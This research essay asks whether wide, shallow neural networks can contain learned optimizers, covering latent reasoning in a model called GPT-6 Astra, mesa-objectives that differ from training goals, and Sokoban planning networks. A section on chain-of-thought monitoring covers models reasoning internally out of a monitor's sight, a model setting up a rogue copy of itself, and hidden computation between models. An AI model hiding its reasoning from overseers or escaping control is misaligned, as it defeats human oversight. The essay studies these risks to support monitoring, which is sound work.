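Width also plays a part in at least some of Astra's results. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* found that adding 500 counting tokens as filler to competition problems raised the model's score by 12 percentage points. Filler adds no layers, so Astra already had enough depth to solve more of these problems than it did without filler. The result doesn't show whether filler helps with searches in which each step depends on the last, because Astra already scored 100 per cent on the chains of look-ups and nobody tested Sudoku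 with filler. It also doesn't show that OpenAI made Astra wider than earlier models.

Better training could have taught the model to make better use of its existing layers. The later layers of open models often contribute little, so a model that used them more would perform more serial steps with the same number of layers. Raschka thinks improved training methods and data are the main reasons for Astra's overall success. Subramani reports that OpenAI attributes the gains without chain of thought to a more intelligent model, not to recurrence. He objects that this doesn't identify a mechanism, and that something specific must allow the model to retrieve more facts in a row and combine them.

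A model can seem to reason through a combined question when it is only recalling the answer from its training data. When Subramani first heard of the half-hour horizon, he suspected that Astra had been trained on the test problems. He no longer thinks this is likely, because Astra also did well on questions he had just made up. But its success on those questions doesn't rule out that its training data included problems from the benchmarks used to measure the horizon.

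Even a new question can involve connections that a model saw in training. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) describes a stricter test, in which models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, are trained on invented facts. No document can contain the answer to a question that combines them, so a correct answer shows that the model joined the facts internally. The models failed to combine two invented facts but could combine an invented fact with a real one. Each model had the same number of layers in both cases, so how a model has learned its facts affects how many it can chain together. Broader or more varied training data might therefore let a model chain together one more fact without more layers.

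The published tests of Astra distinguish between only some of these explanations. The multi-hop questions were newly written, so Astra probably hadn't memorized the answers, and the filler test shows that too little room for parallel computation limited its performance in mathematics. Depth, training and the use of existing layers may all have changed between GPT-5.5 and Astra, and outsiders can't vary them one at a time. With an open looped model, a researcher can run a cleaner experiment by training it on invented facts and then changing only the number of passes. If more passes let the model chain more of those facts together, neither memorized answers nor additional weights could explain the improvement.

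## Whether a wide, shallow network can contain a learned optimizer

A model that recalls four facts in a row without writing anything down may never compare one option with another, so it isn't necessarily searching. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* requires a mesa-optimizer to compare options by an objective represented inside it.

The network's objective can differ from the one training rewards, because training checks only the outputs. "Risks from Learned Optimization" gives the example of an agent trained to reach doors in mazes where every door happens to be red. The agent may have learned to look for doors or for red things, and its behaviour won't show which until it enters a maze with blue doors.

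Could a wide, shallow network be an optimizer of this kind? There are at least four possible answers:

- Depth is the limit. Planning takes many successive steps, so a shallow network has to write most of it down.
- Width is enough for a weak optimizer. A network can score a fixed set of options in parallel and take the best.
- Width favours heuristics. A network that stores enough rules can act well without searching at all.
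- The forward pass is the wrong unit. A shallow network that runs thousands of times in a row is a deep process, so the optimizer may be the whole run.

### What pushes training towards search

The 2019 paper's main argument compares optimization done during training with optimization done when the network runs. It measures both in bits, where each bit halves the set of remaining options. Suppose training can apply P bits in total, and the network will face N kinds of situation that each need a different policy. Building a network that applies x bits at run time uses up f(x) bits of training, and the rest is spread over the N situations. Each situation then gets

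(P − f(x))/N + x

bits. Suppose each run-time bit costs 1,000 bits of training. With 100 situations, adding one run-time bit costs each situation ten bits of tuned rules, so training should produce heuristics. With 100,000 situations it costs each a hundredth of a bit, so training should produce search. The paper calls this a toy model, but it explains why varied tasks favour a mesa-optimizer.

Width affects how large x can be but doesn't change N. A network that scores M complete options and takes the best applies at most log₂ M bits. A thousand options give about ten bits, and doubling the width adds one more. A serial search that reliably picks the best of ten continuations gains about 3.3 bits at every step, or about 33 bits in ten steps. A wide network can match that if the ten choices are independent, because it can then make them all at once.

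The pressure to compress is weaker in a wide network. Training tends to favour simple solutions, and a general method for solving mazes has a shorter description than a long list of turns. But a network with plenty of capacity can store the list, as sparse expert models do with answers. Extra capacity therefore makes a search easier to represent but less necessary. Running the same layers repeatedly increases the pressure to compress, since every step has to use the same weights.

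Limits on running time also make learned search less likely. *Risks from Learned Optimization* predicts that penalizing running time will lead training to prepare heuristics in advance, and a small, fixed number of layers strictly limits running time. The paper also conjectures that neither the shallowest nor the smallest circuit that solves a problem can be a mesa-optimizer. The conjecture about the shallowest circuit has little bearing on real networks, because that circuit may be far too wide to build.

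Some of the other conditions have little to do with width. Predicting what people will do may require a model of how they plan, which a network could reuse for its own planning. Memory also helps, because a system that saves intermediate results can continue a search later, though width provides only room for those results and no extra time to use them. But if a program outside the model samples a hundred answers and keeps the best, the model has less need to search internally.

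Finally, training has to be able to arrive at a search algorithm through small improvements. This is probably easier for parallel scoring, where a better score for any one option helps immediately, than for a serial search, where later steps are useless until the earlier ones work.

### Choosing among 1,000 stored plans

A network with a few layers can pick the best of 1,000 plans stored in its weights for the situation in its input. If the situation is a vector of 4,096 numbers and each plan has its own list of 4,096 weights, scoring every plan takes about 4.1 million multiplications, which can all run in parallel. Finding the highest score then takes ten rounds of comparing pairs, or about one step of attention if the highest score is well above the rest.

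If this counts as a search, then every language model is an optimizer, since its last step scores every token in the vocabulary. Image classifiers would be optimizers too, although the 2019 paper says they generally are not. The post *Searching for Searching for Search* tries to define search tightly but ends up with a definition too broad to be useful. It adds that many algorithms that fit the definition don't suggest any overarching goal.

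The source of the scores is a better test of whether the network contains a learned optimizer. If training adjusted each plan's weights separately, the score for plan 17 reflects only how well plan 17 did in similar situations, and the network contains a thousand competing rules with no common objective. If the network instead predicted the outcome of every plan and applied one criterion, such as cost, to all 1,000 predictions, it would fully meet the definition. This would take a few more layers and a great deal of width.

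A wide, shallow network can therefore contain a learned optimizer in principle, though a weak one. Such an optimizer applies only ten bits of optimization and can't produce a plan it hasn't stored.

A weak optimizer can still have the wrong objective. The 2019 paper argues that limits on running time favour objectives that take little computation and usually match what training rewards. In its example from human evolution, a child who cared only about spreading its genes would have to work out that stubbing a toe slightly reduces its chances of reproducing twenty years later. Caring about pain directly avoids this calculation. A shallow network has few steps for such inferences, so any objective it learns is more likely to be a shortcut of this kind.

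### Composing a ten-step plan

Now suppose the network has no stored plans and must produce a complete ten-step plan before acting. It has ten possible actions at each step, which makes ten billion possible plans, and the effect of each action depends on the outcome of the previous one. Even a network wide enough to try every plan at once would have to simulate the ten steps of each plan one after another, unless it could combine steps.

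If the goal is known and actions can be traced backwards, the network can search from both ends. Searching five steps from each end produces 100,000 partial plans in each direction, which the network then has to match. This halves the number of rounds and cuts the width from ten billion to about 200,000. If the network can score actions well enough to pick the right one at each step, it needs only 100 evaluations, but in ten rounds. If each round takes three layers to predict the outcomes, score them and choose, the whole plan takes 30 layers, and a six-layer network would complete two steps.

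Whether stored plans can replace serial search depends on how common good plans are. If one plan in 1,000 works, a store of 1,000 random plans has a 63 per cent chance of containing at least one that works. If one in a million works, the chance is 0.1 per cent. A trained store does better than a random one when the same situations keep coming up, but not when each situation is new.

The four positions predict different results for the two tasks:

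| Position | Choosing among 1,000 stored plans | Composing ten dependent steps |
|---|---|---|
| Depth is the limit | A shallow network succeeds in one pass | It fails at any realistic width unless it writes down steps |
| Width is enough for a weak optimizer | One criterion ranks all the plans | It returns the best stored plan, even if a better one could be composed |
| Width favours heuristics | Features of the situation trigger a plan, with no common criterion | It succeeds in familiar situations and fails on new combinations |
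| The whole run is the optimizer | One pass may be enough | Each pass adds or revises a step, and more passes improve the plan |

### When a plan has to be written down

The argument that depth is the limit matters most for monitoring. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argue in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that any sufficiently long chain of serial reasoning in a transformer must pass through the model's chain of thought. On tasks that need less serial reasoning, a model may tend to write its reasoning out but doesn't have to. A monitor can still catch misbehaviour on these tasks, but a harmless-looking chain of thought is not strong evidence of safety, because the model could have done the harmful reasoning internally.

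Sheffield and colleagues apply the argument to plans such as setting up a rogue copy of a model inside the company that runs it. They accept that a model can consider many strategies in parallel, but say that it might eventually have to develop and revise one of them. In that case, a wide network could produce a shortlist of strategies but would need successive steps to turn one into a workable plan.

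This argument is convincing for plans that need hundreds of revisions, but less so for short ones. By the count above, a ten-step plan takes about 30 layers, and many large models have around 60. Such a model might fit the plan into one pass, but only if it had learned to predict outcomes in many different layers. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that fewer tasks will require written reasoning as models get better at reasoning internally. According to Sheffield and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is already substantially harder to monitor than that of OpenAI's earlier models, though the cause is unclear.

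Korbak and colleagues also leave open whether the most serious harms require difficult reasoning. They expect that sabotage and escaping human control usually would, because both involve planning ahead and avoiding detection. But if people routinely trust AI systems with high-stakes tasks, even a weak optimizer could do serious damage by making one bad choice from a short list.

### The optimizer as the whole run

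A model that writes out its plan as text can spread the planning over several forward passes. It might propose a step in one pass, find a flaw in it in a later pass, and replace it in another. The text would hold the candidates and the model's weights would supply the criterion for choosing among them, so someone reading the text could follow the search without necessarily learning its goal.

The best evidence for an optimizer spread over many passes comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. Boxes can't be pulled, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) reverse-engineers a network that learned the game from rewards alone, without built-in planning. Before each move, the network runs its three layers three times, for a total of nine layers in sequence, and it keeps its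 internal state from one move to the next.

The network stores its plan in maps of the board. A high value on a square in one map means a box there will go right, and other maps cover the other directions. The network extends paths forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets in parallel. When a path hits an obstacle, negative values spread back along it and erase it. Where two paths compete, each suppresses the other until only the stronger one remains.

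Clearing the values that 59 of these plan maps had carried over from the previous step cut the share of levels solved by 57.6 per cent. Clearing 37 non-plan maps in the same way cut it by 10.5 per cent, while clearing 37 randomly chosen plan maps cut it by 41.3 per cent. The network therefore uses the stored plan when it plays.

Taufeeque and colleagues call the network a mesa-optimizer and treat the values in its maps as a learned objective. A strict reader could object that the network doesn't explicitly represent part of this objective. Training penalized the network 0.1 points per step, but the maps contain no measure of path length. The network extends paths in parallel and, without comparing their lengths, usually takes the shorter one because it connects a box to a target first. Still, the network builds new paths and discards those that fail, which is much closer to search than to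 recalling a stored answer. Multiplying the strength of the connections that extend its paths by 1.4 even let it solve a 40 × 40 level, although it had trained only on 10 × 10 boards.

Nine layers were not always enough to finish a plan. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024), an earlier study of this type of network, found that the network's plan predicted moves about 50 steps ahead and became longer and better over the first few steps. At the start of some levels, the network moved in circles, which gave it more passes before it acted on a plan. Much of the search within each pass ran in parallel, but the complete search took several passes.

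An ordinary language model has to carry a search from one pass to the next in text. If many models exchanged vectors instead, they could form a single hidden computation. Sheffield and colleagues therefore suggest tracking both the total amount of computation between readable exchanges and its depth. This total is already large when one transformer reads a long text, even though the model's longest chain of steps is short.

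### What to look for inside a network

Finding that a network represents a future move isn't enough to show that it searches. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024) found that Leela, a strong chess network, represents future moves and that these representations affect its choice of move. But the paper examined only a single line of play and did not test whether Leela compares several lines, which the paper says one might call search. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) reports look-ahead of up to seven moves and evidence that the network considers several lines. Both results are evidence against the view that the network only reacts to patterns on the board, but neither shows that it scores each line by a common criterion.

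The evidence from language models is weaker still. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) gave Qwen-3 models sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where a model has to anticipate "accountant" to choose "an" rather than "a". Only models with at least 14 billion parameters succeeded consistently. Smaller models failed even though they also had internal features that favoured the right answer. Larger models are usually wider and deeper, so the result doesn't separate the effects of width and depth. Anticipating one word also doesn't require comparing alternatives.

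*Where's the Plan?* (2026) separates information that a researcher can detect in a network from information that the network uses. It tests for use by swapping internal values between runs, as Brauer and colleagues did with filler tokens. The same method could distinguish the four positions.

For the stored plans, a researcher could look for the values that represent the criterion and change them, for example from low cost to high speed. If the network applies one criterion to predicted outcomes, this change should re-rank all 1,000 plans by speed. A network with a separate rule for each plan would have no single place to make the change. Suppressing the winning plan is a weaker test, because a runner-up would replace it in either kind of network.

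For the ten-step plan, the researcher could replace the predicted outcome of step 4 at the layer where it first appears. If the network composes the plan, steps 5 to 10 should change to fit the new outcome, one after another in later layers. If it recalls complete plans, the later steps should either stay the same or all switch together to another stored plan. The researcher could also count the layers over which the changes spread to find how many serial steps the network needs. In a wide network that combines steps in parallel, the changes would reach step 10 in fewer layers.

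Improvement with extra computing time is another clue that a network is searching, because extra passes should help an unfinished search but add little to a stored rule. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that plans appeared in a Sokoban network during training at the same time as the ability to benefit from extra passes.

A researcher could test whether the search extends over the whole run by changing what passes from one step to the next. This is the internal state in the Sokoban network and mainly the text in a language model. Korbak and colleagues suggest altering a written chain of thought and checking whether the answer changes. If a model finishes the same ten-step plan after someone rewrites the outcome of step 4 in its text, it probably composed the plan before writing it down.
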